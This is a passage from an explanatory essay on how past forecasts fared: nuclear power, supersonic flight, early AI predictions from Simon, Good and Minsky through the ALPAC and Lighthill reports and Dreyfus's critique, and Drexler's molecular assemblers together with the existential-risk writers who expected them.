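Supporters of nuclear power can fairly object to calling it a failure, because it has succeeded in some places despite supplying only 9 percent of the world's electricity. France went from almost no nuclear electricity to close to 80 percent within three decades, and Penney writes in *Who Killed Nuclear Energy and How to Revive It* that Ontario's reactors replaced its coal plants. A 1970 prediction that an industrial country could get most of its electricity from fission by 2000 would have been right.

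Whether nuclear power met expectations therefore depends on which prediction is being judged. French reactors transformed the country's electricity supply, but they did not make electricity too cheap to meter. Grubler puts their total cost at about three US cents per kilowatt-hour in 1998 money, which was attractive but still significant. Nor did they bring the wider transformation that Strauss had imagined. France had cleaner air than neighbouring countries that burned more coal, but life there was not very different. Still, France showed that reactors could spread much further than they did in the United States, and that skeptics were wrong to think nuclear power could never supply most of a country's electricity.

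The supersonic forecasts can't be defended in the same way, because supersonic flight didn't become an ordinary way to travel in any country. British Airways carried about 2.5 million passengers on Concorde in nearly 28 years, or roughly 250 a day.

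## What did early AI researchers predict, and how long did it take?

In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of artificial intelligence predicted that machines would match human thinking within ten to thirty years. The dates passed, governments cut funding, and by the mid-1970s most researchers had become wary of such forecasts. Some of the predictions came true decades late. A computer beat the world chess champion 30 years after the predicted date, and AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics 59 years after it.

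### Dates for thinking machines

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, and they published it as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create". He then made four forecasts for the next ten years, which Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes in full:

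- A digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
- It would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- It would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
- "Most theories in psychology" would be written as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about how such programs behave.

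The speech drew criticism immediately. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words.

In 1959 I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former wartime codebreaker, guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant some time between 1972 and 1989. He thought such a machine could design a better one, and he expected an "explosion" of progress to follow. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He defined this as a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By 1970 his date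 was 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's expected wait grew from 16 years to 24, though he was not describing exactly the same machine each time. His predicted date moved two years later for every year that passed, the same rate as in Turchi's rule for fusion.

Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his listeners' lifetime. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that meant by the mid-1990s.

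Newspapers went further than the researchers. In July 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, in a simulation on an IBM computer. After fifty attempts it could tell left from right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Five days later the paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark I, was a room-sized device with a grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images.

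### Two predictions that people often misreport

People often quote Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tracked down the original and found that Simon did not expect machines to take every job.

Simon's argument relied on comparative advantage. Suppose a machine is 100 times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at driving an excavator. A company with a limited number of machines will use them for bookkeeping and leave the excavator to a person, even though the machine is better at both. Simon thought people would keep jobs that involved working in rough physical surroundings, solving some kinds of problems, or serving customers face to face.

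The context shows that Simon expected less social change than the quotation suggests, but he still said machines would be technologically capable of any work by 1980, and they were not. So Muehlhauser seems too generous in concluding that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI at all.

The other prediction comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine by Brad Darrach. He quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen and that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get along a straight corridor.

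The article is therefore not good evidence of what Minsky thought, and his own later account is not much better. He recalled believing that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years to build, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him saying so dates from 1981.

### What other researchers expected

Many experts were much more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, expected a period in which people and computers would think together before machines could do much alone. He suggested that this period might last 15 years but added that it "may be 10 or 500".

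The earliest known survey of experts dates from 1972. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Twenty-seven percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article barely describes how the poll was conducted.

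AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* calculates that the median answer pointed to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under Mullins's scoring rule, that prediction would count as a success if such a machine arrived by 2037. The typical expert in 1972 was far more cautious than Good or Minsky had been. But the survey came after several years of disappointment, so it doesn't show what the same people would have answered in 1960.

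### Why the optimism seemed reasonable

In 1955 Minsky, Shannon, John McCarthy and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College studying how to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in a single summer.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, argue that this plan was plausible at the time. The four organisers had built machines or created the theory behind them, and they were used to reducing a complicated problem to a simple model and then improving it. Computers could already do long calculations that had required highly trained people. Nobody had yet found that tasks people consider hard, such as algebra, are often easy for computers, while recognising a face or understanding a sentence is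 extremely difficult for them, so it was natural to assume that a machine that could do a mathematician's work would soon be able to do what a small child can.

The first programs also did well. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote one that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on logic. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion. It also learned to play better than Samuel himself, which weakened the common objection that a computer can only give back what its programmer put in.

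Some of these successes were less impressive than they sounded. Dreyfus traced a proof found by a geometry program to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. One admirer had written that the greatest mathematicians had missed the proof for 2,000 years. In 1960 the program's author predicted that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not do so in that time.

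### What went wrong

The most general obstacle was what Michie calls the "combinatorial explosion", the field's "natural enemy". A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent then has about 35 replies. A program that looks *d* moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, must therefore consider about

35^*d* positions

Looking four moves ahead means checking 1.5 million positions, which takes 25 minutes on a computer that checks 1,000 per second. Looking eight moves ahead would take the same computer 71 years. A computer a million times faster could look only about four moves further in the same time. Programmers can skip branches that cannot affect the choice, which at best doubles the depth, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth.

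Checkers has fewer moves to consider than chess because captures are compulsory and pieces block each other, so success at checkers was a poor guide to how hard chess would be. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves.

Knowledge can sometimes make the search unnecessary. In one of Michie's examples, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A program that tries every arrangement will never finish on a large enough board. But opposite corners have the same colour, and every domino covers one white and one black square, so the task is impossible. A person can see this in a moment, but researchers did not know how to make a program find such facts for itself.

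Many early programs worked only on toy problems, set in small artificial worlds with a few objects and rules. Researchers at Edinburgh studied an imaginary blind robot that could pick things up, let go of them and move between two places. To reason about the robot in formal logic, they had to state what each action left unchanged, because logic alone does not imply that a box stays where it is when the robot puts down something else. That can take 30 extra statements for 3 actions and 10 facts, and 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 facts. Michie reports that automatic reasoning became intractable even in the toy version.

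Outside such worlds, programs also needed common sense. Michie points out that a computer had already guided astronauts to the Moon, using equations that covered nearly everything likely to happen. A trip to the local tobacconist would have been much harder for a machine, since the stairs might be blocked, the door locked or the street wet.

Finally, the computers were slow and had little memory. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits, or about 9 kilobytes. In 1961 Minsky thought its successor, the 704, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than a 704. More speed would not have made most of the early programs succeed, because of the exponential growth described above, but it later made possible the methods that replaced them.

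### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its funding. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed the Russian sentences onto punched cards. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that within three to five years machines might be able to translate in important areas of several languages.

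*Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), a front-page New York Times story, reported that the Georgetown-IBM system had a vocabulary of only 250 words but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to how many it could store. The storage claim was probably true, but vocabulary was not the main difficulty. The system had just six grammar rules, yet it raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

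Translating correctly often requires knowledge of the world as well as a dictionary and grammar rules. Michie repeats an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councilmen refused a group of women a permit to demonstrate. The reason given is that "they" feared violence in one version and that "they" advocated revolution in the other. English uses "they" for both groups, but French normally needs *ils* for the councilmen and *elles* for the women. To choose the right pronoun, a translator has to know that councils tend to fear violence and that demonstrators are more likely to want a revolution.

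In 1964 the US agencies that funded the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had already argued with McCarthy about AI at a 1961 discussion. McCarthy called Pierce's general picture of computing "almost completely false", and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky then offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

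A committee draft by Pierce (1965) found that after eight years of work at Georgetown, people still had to correct the machine translations, and the corrected versions took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations. The final report, ALPAC (1966), recommended research into language and better tools for human translators. Nelson (1967) wrote in the journal Science that the report's main finding was that machines had not yet translated general scientific text without human help, and that no such translation was "in immediate prospect".

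The ALPAC committee had said that machine translation would not arrive soon, but many people understood it to mean that it never would. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the committee's report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless. The committee was right about the near future, but it judged the technology mainly as a replacement for human translators, even though some scientists at the time were content with rough translations that arrived quickly.

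### The Lighthill report and the first AI winter

McCarthy's *Artificial Intelligence* (1973) explains that the head of Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of the country's university research, asked Sir James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill was a distinguished expert on fluid dynamics, not computing. He concluded that no part of AI had had the impact its researchers had promised, and that they had underestimated the combinatorial explosion. The council published his survey, with comments by Michie and other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

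Historians often date the first AI winter, when funding and interest fell after failed predictions, to about 1973. The Pentagon's research agency also reduced its AI spending around then. But Muehlhauser found that histories of the field conflict. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote AI's best-known textbook, describe "a dose of reality" from 1966 to 1973, beginning with the ALPAC report. In 1969, a book by Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on simple neural networks, and funding for research on them almost disappeared afterward. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson instead calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because promising applications kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, remembered MIT's laboratory in 1974 as in "explosive growth".

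These accounts are easier to reconcile if there was no single AI winter. American research on machine translation lost its funding after 1966, neural network research after 1969 and AI research at British universities after 1973, while other projects continued to grow. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" only in 1984, to warn of what might happen next, when companies were investing heavily in programs that imitated human specialists.

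Historians agree more widely that, by the mid-1970s, most researchers had realised human-level AI would be much harder to achieve than they had thought. In 1977 McCarthy said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it could take anywhere from five to 500 years.

### What Hubert Dreyfus got right and wrong

The best-known skeptic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had likewise succeeded early at simple tasks and then run into unexpected difficulties. He wrote that pattern recognition had not even had the easy early successes.

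Dreyfus thought the reason was that people do not think only by following explicit steps. A good chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, and then begins to calculate. A person betting on a horse usually considers its age and past results, but can also consider a jockey's quarrel with the owner. A programmer cannot list every fact that might matter, and a machine that checked them all would never finish.

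Armstrong and colleagues (2013), in *AI prediction case study 2*, call Dreyfus's arguments "astoundingly prescient". Muehlhauser also finds them largely correct and says that the field hardly responded to them. Programs made of hand-written rules stalled, largely for the reasons Dreyfus gave. He also suggested that a chess player who could leave the calculations to a machine would be formidable, and in the 2000s teams of people and computers beat strong players and strong programs.

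Dreyfus was wrong to treat these difficulties as limits on digital computers. He thought computers could master chess and Go only to a small extent, called translation of natural language "totally intractable", and wrote that "the boundary is near". Computers have since beaten the best players at both games, and they translate ordinary text well.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) correctly argued that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as evidence that no method could work, and never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. Papert also pointed out that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus. But Papert's claim that there was "no stagnation" proved wrong over the next decade.

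Modern AI partly supports both men. It learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and it runs on networks of simple units, most of whose roles are hard to describe. That resembles the new kind of machine Shannon imagined in 1961, in a passage Dreyfus quoted with approval. But the networks run on digital computers, which Dreyfus thought would not be enough.

Dreyfus's skepticism in 1965 was more than a lucky guess, because he explained why the existing methods would disappoint. Some readers of Armstrong and colleagues' analysis object that he answered "never" to everything and so was bound to be right sometimes. His reasons did support the claim "not by 1967", but they did not support "never", because researchers could change their methods.

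### When the forecasts came true

None of Simon and Newell's four forecasts came true by their deadline of November 1967. When each one did come true depends on how strictly one reads its wording.

| Forecast | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | 1997 | 1997 |
| Important new theorem | 1996 | 2026 |
| Music that critics value | 1990s | No agreed date |
| Most psychological theories as programs | 1970s | Not fulfilled |

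The chess forecast is the easiest to match to a date. In 1968 the best programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, a page on a site that collects AI predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Deep Blue never held the official title, but Simon had made an exception for rules that barred computers. Many early researchers had believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue won largely by examining up to 200 million positions per second, and it could do nothing except play chess.

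On a lenient reading, the theorem prediction came true in October 1996, when a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The program found the proof without human help after searching for about eight days. But few mathematicians outside that area had heard of the problem, so it is debatable whether the theorem was "important".

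The results of 2026 leave no such doubt. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, 2026). In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day it was certified by the community that maintains Lean, software that checks every step of a proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

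Humans had posed both problems, and Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann proof until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Neither result qualifies if "discover" means that the machine must think of the statement as well as prove it, but that reading seems too strict, because mathematicians often get credit for proving other people's conjectures.

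The other two forecasts are harder to settle. A computer had already produced a string quartet before Simon spoke. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, one by a human imitator and one by David Cope's composing program, and voted that the program's piece was the real Bach. The result was impressive, but the listeners were not critics, and the program was imitating a style that Bach invented.

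By the 1970s many psychologists described memory and reasoning as information processing, which arguably satisfies the part of the forecast about "qualitative statements". But most theories of personality, emotion or social behaviour have never taken that form.

Machine translation also took longer than predicted. Dostert expected it in 1957–59, and by the mid-1960s a few US agencies were using rough machine translations from Russian. Hutchins's *Machine Translation* describes a revival of research in the 1980s, and later systems learned from large collections of human translations. In 2012, CIO's *Computerized language translation started 58 years ago* reported that a smartphone could translate the sentences from the 1954 demonstration in about ten seconds. Machines can now translate most general scientific text without a human editor, which was the test ALPAC applied in 1966, but they reached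 that point about sixty years later than Dostert expected.

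## Why have molecular assemblers not been built, and why did early existential-risk writers expect them?

Machines that translate and play chess arrived decades late, but no one has built a molecular assembler. An assembler is a proposed machine, smaller than a bacterium, that would build products, including copies of itself, by positioning reactive molecules. The American engineer Eric Drexler made the case for assemblers in the 1980s, and several of the first writers on human extinction ranked them alongside artificial intelligence as a danger. Biochemists have since completed the first step Drexler proposed, designing new proteins. The later steps need tools that nobody has made, and no government has paid for a large project to make them.

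### From proteins to assemblers

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. If a large molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, chemists can seldom remove one particular atom and leave the rest. Drexler proposed positional control, in which a machine would hold a reactive molecule against one chosen spot so that it could react only there. Living cells already contain programmable molecular machines called ribosomes, which join amino acids into proteins in the order that a strand of RNA specifies.

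In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler described a path with three steps. Biochemists would learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, then combine those proteins into machines with arms and tools. These machines would build a second generation of machines, made of stiffer materials and able to work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures.

The first step looked hopeless to many biochemists because nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that designers did not need to understand every protein. A protein of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only a tiny fraction fold predictably, an engineer has many to choose from.

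The 1981 paper gave no date and warned against underestimating the time and effort required. Drexler was bolder in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which called the second-generation machines "assemblers" and said they would let people build almost anything that natural law allows. It predicted that "these developments will sweep the world within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036.

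Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), analysed how such machines might work. One problem is that heat makes any small arm tremble. If the arm behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, its tip typically strays from its intended position by

*σ* = √(*k*_B*T* ÷ *k*)

where *T* is the temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times softer strays by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than that distance, so it would often hit the wrong atom. This is why Drexler wanted to replace floppy proteins with stiff materials such as diamond.

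### Self-replication and gray goo

A single assembler would be almost useless. If it placed a million atoms per second, it would need 19 billion years to build 12 grams of diamond, so it would have to copy itself first.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's 1986 calculation. An assembler made of a billion atoms, placing a million atoms per second, would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. The number of assemblers would double every 1,000 seconds, reaching over 68 billion after 36 doublings, or ten hours. If the atoms were carbon, the assemblers would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and outweigh the Earth after about 38, though they would run out of raw material long before that.

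Drexler used the same arithmetic to warn that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* reprints the passage. This danger became known as the gray goo problem.

Drexler's later designs dropped free-roaming replicators. *Nanosystems* describes a desktop factory in which tiny fixed arms and conveyors assemble small parts into larger ones. Such a factory could build another factory, so production could still grow exponentially. By June 2004 Drexler was saying publicly that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004).

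The factory would be fast because its parts are small. An arm a millionth as long as an ordinary robot's would travel a millionth as far on each stroke. At the same speed, it would make a million times as many strokes per second, so the factory could process its own weight in material a million times faster.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a family of carbon molecules. In a September 2001 article in Scientific American, he argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. In a typical reaction, some five to fifteen atoms move together in a space about a nanometre across. Smalley said an assembler would need a finger to control each atom, but the fingers would themselves be made of atoms and would not all fit. He also said an atom would bond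 to the finger holding it and might not come off.

Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003. The magazine Chemical & Engineering News published it that December with three further letters, and *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler said that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, had no such fingers and did not need them. Atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine has to guide only the molecule.

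Smalley took this as agreement that fingers could not work, and asked what would replace them. He argued that a machine using enzymes would need water and could not make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology, and that one working without water would depend on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

Drexler replied that the factory would contain no enzymes. Its conveyors and arms would bring molecules together in a dry environment, and holding them in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the molecules or the angle of approach, or choose a different product. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list". In his last letter,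 he accused Drexler and his supporters of having "scared our children".

Smalley's argument about fingers failed because Drexler's published designs did not include any. Smalley was also wrong to suggest that enzyme-like chemistry needs water. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) points out, for instance, that the protein complex that releases oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment.

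Smalley's question about the list was much better. Drexler could cite calculations and similar reactions in ordinary chemistry, but almost no experiments in which a machine had built something this way. He said his analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny, which is weak evidence if few people tried to test it in a laboratory. Smalley treated the lack of a working plan as proof that assemblers were impossible, when it showed only that they were not close to being built.

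In his first letter, Drexler attributed to Smalley himself the remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong. The first half has been true of assemblers, which are taking longer than their proponents expected.

### The 2006 review and the missing money

In December 2003 Congress ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could work as a manufacturing method. Self-assembly means molecules fit together by themselves, as water molecules do when they form ice. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, easily concluded that self-assembly could make materials and simple devices. Its committee then chose to consider the harder question of whether factories could build complex objects with molecular precision.

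One difficulty for any such factory is error. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, an object that takes *N* steps comes out perfect with probability

(1 − *p*)^*N*

If an assembler builds an object of a billion atoms one atom at a time, an error rate of one in a million gives essentially no chance of a perfect copy. One in a billion gives a 37 percent chance, and one in 100 billion gives 99 percent. Some cells copy DNA with about one error in 100 billion, which Drexler cited in 1981 as evidence that such accuracy is possible. But cells achieve it by checking and correcting their work, which simple self-assembly cannot do. However, a practical factory would tolerate some faulty parts.

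The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but lacked experiments on many central ideas. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it. The speed, error rate, efficiency and range of reactions that such factories could eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which came 54 years before a rocket first put a satellite into orbit, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

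The committee neither endorsed nor refuted the theory, and it recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to something real. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, presented the review as a call for experimentation towards molecular manufacturing.

By then the US government was spending heavily on nanotechnology, but mostly on things other than molecular assemblers. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001, defined nanotechnology broadly enough to include new coatings, catalysts and electronic materials. According to The New Atlantis (2004), politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, while the industry had modest aims such as stain-free trousers. In a later edition of his book, Drexler wrote that nanotechnology funding had grown partly "through relabeling". He told Open Philanthropy (2015) that the word "nanotechnology"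 now often refers to "substantially unrelated areas of materials science".

That choice was defensible because a materials scientist could propose an experiment for next year, while Drexler's supporters could not yet offer a research plan. Politics also mattered. The Foresight Institute says that Smalley, a leading spokesman for the national initiative, attacked assemblers because he feared that public alarm about them would threaten the initiative's funding. Drexler blamed the slow progress on the "dangerous illusion" that assemblers were infeasible. Nobody knows what a well-funded programme would have achieved, just as nobody knows what fusion research would have achieved with the larger budgets that Congress never provided. In a small exception to the lack of funding, the US Department of Energy later supported an attempt to sharpen microscope tips by removing individual atoms.

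### What researchers have built so far

In 1981 Drexler wrote that anyone who denied the feasibility of advanced molecular machines had to defend one of three claims: that nobody would ever be able to design proteins, that proteins could not form complex machines, or that protein machines could not build a second generation of machines.

The first claim has turned out to be false. By 1988 Drexler could cite a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch, which was more than twice as stable as typical natural proteins of its size. Artificial intelligence later made prediction and design much easier. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many natural proteins with near-experimental accuracy, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. The second claim was always doubtful, because cells contain complex protein machines. The third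 remains untested. Today's designed proteins mostly bind to other molecules or speed up reactions, and none is a programmable arm that can build in diamond.

Chemists have also made progress with other materials. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology introduced DNA origami, in which about 200 short strands of DNA fold a long one into a chosen shape about 100 nanometres wide. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a thread and joins amino acids in a set order, like a very slow ribosome that can make only one product. Neither is an assembler, and Open Philanthropy excludes DNA origami from "atomically precise manufacturing", its term for what Drexler proposed, because it does not let people program the construction of large objects.

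The results closest to Drexler's original idea came in 2026 from CBN Nano Technologies, a subsidiary of the Canadian Bank Note Company. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally uses a sharp tip to examine a flat surface. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, the company's researchers instead made the tip the workpiece and used tall molecules scattered across the flat surface as tools. The operator lines up one of these molecules with a chosen hydrogen atom on the tip and brings the two together until the molecule pulls the atom off.

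The company then moved from removing atoms to adding them. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon and attaching more carbon to build short chains. In June, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reported work on both adding and removing atoms. Two of the co-authors, Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, have advocated assemblers for decades.

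These experiments are strong evidence against the sticky-fingers objection in its general form, because the tools released the carbon where the operators wanted it. Smalley's prediction that the list would be short has held up better. According to a company scientist's biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company can remove hydrogen, carbon and silicon and can add carbon in pairs. The scientist joined its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008, so even this list took at least 18 years. Building an object of a billion atoms at one atom per second would also take 32 years, and the tools are still made by ordinary chemistry.

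Informed people still disagree about whether assemblers will ever work. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *My Critique Of Drexler* that little in *Nanosystems* "is likely to be very wrong". The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a former believer, says in *Nanotechnology*, a web page begun in 1995 and revised in July 2026, that molecular technology has instead become "wet, stochastic and dirty". Shalizi still thinks Drexler's idea was worth pursuing, but expects powerful molecular machines that resemble biology more than clockwork. The evidence from proteins and DNA fits that expectation well. The 2026 experiments make the clockwork version look less far-fetched, though they provide little evidence about its cost or speed.

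### Why existential-risk writers expected assemblers

Drexler was among the first to propose a technology in technical detail and also warn that it might end life on Earth. He co-founded the Foresight Institute to help "prepare society for anticipated advanced technologies". Many of the people who later worried about AI first worried about nanotechnology.

One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known writers on the danger of extinction from AI. In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, he wrote that Drexler was "now giving the ballpark figure of 2013" for nanotechnology. He added, "My own guess would be no later than 2010". He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain and hoped that superintelligent AI would arrive first.

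In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide audience with an article in Wired. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers would quite likely come within 20 years, and wanted people to give up some kinds of research. In *Techno-pipe dreams*, Ball traces Joy's alarm to *Engines of Creation* and to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) expected the technology to help overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s.

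The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, one of the founding works of the field, listed ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the same year, considered molecular manufacturing almost certain by 2025. In 2008 Bostrom's institute at Oxford surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophes. Their median estimate was a 5 percent chance that molecular nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, the same as for superintelligent AI. For nanotechnology accidents, such as gray goo, it was only 0.5 percent.

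| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1986 | Assemblers transform the world in 10 to 50 years | Open until 2036 |
| Drexler | 1993 | Computer devices shrink to molecular size around 2015 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010 | Missed |
| Joy | 2000 | Breakthrough quite likely by 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2003 | Major benefits by the 2020s | Not yet |
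| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2000s | Almost certain by 2025 | Missed |

In a 1993 forecast, now in Elon University's collection of old predictions, Drexler expected computer components to use molecules as building blocks.

These writers had some good reasons to take assemblers seriously. Ribosomes proved that molecular machines could build things, and critics had not found a law of physics that ruled out artificial ones. The possible harm was also so large that even a small probability deserved attention.

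Their dates were much harder to justify. In a 1999 essay, Yudkowsky noted that laboratories could already turn any DNA sequence into a protein and that microscopes could move single atoms. He argued that 100 kilobytes of information from the future could therefore specify a protein that "would give us nanotechnology overnight". That may be true, but discovering the information is most of the work. With 20 kinds of amino acid, a protein only 100 units long has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, and researchers who can make any of them still have to find the right one.

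Joy, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky all drew on Drexler, so their predictions were also not independent. Their agreement added little evidence, and their missed dates should count as fewer than three separate mistakes.

### Should these misses lower trust in the same people's AI forecasts?

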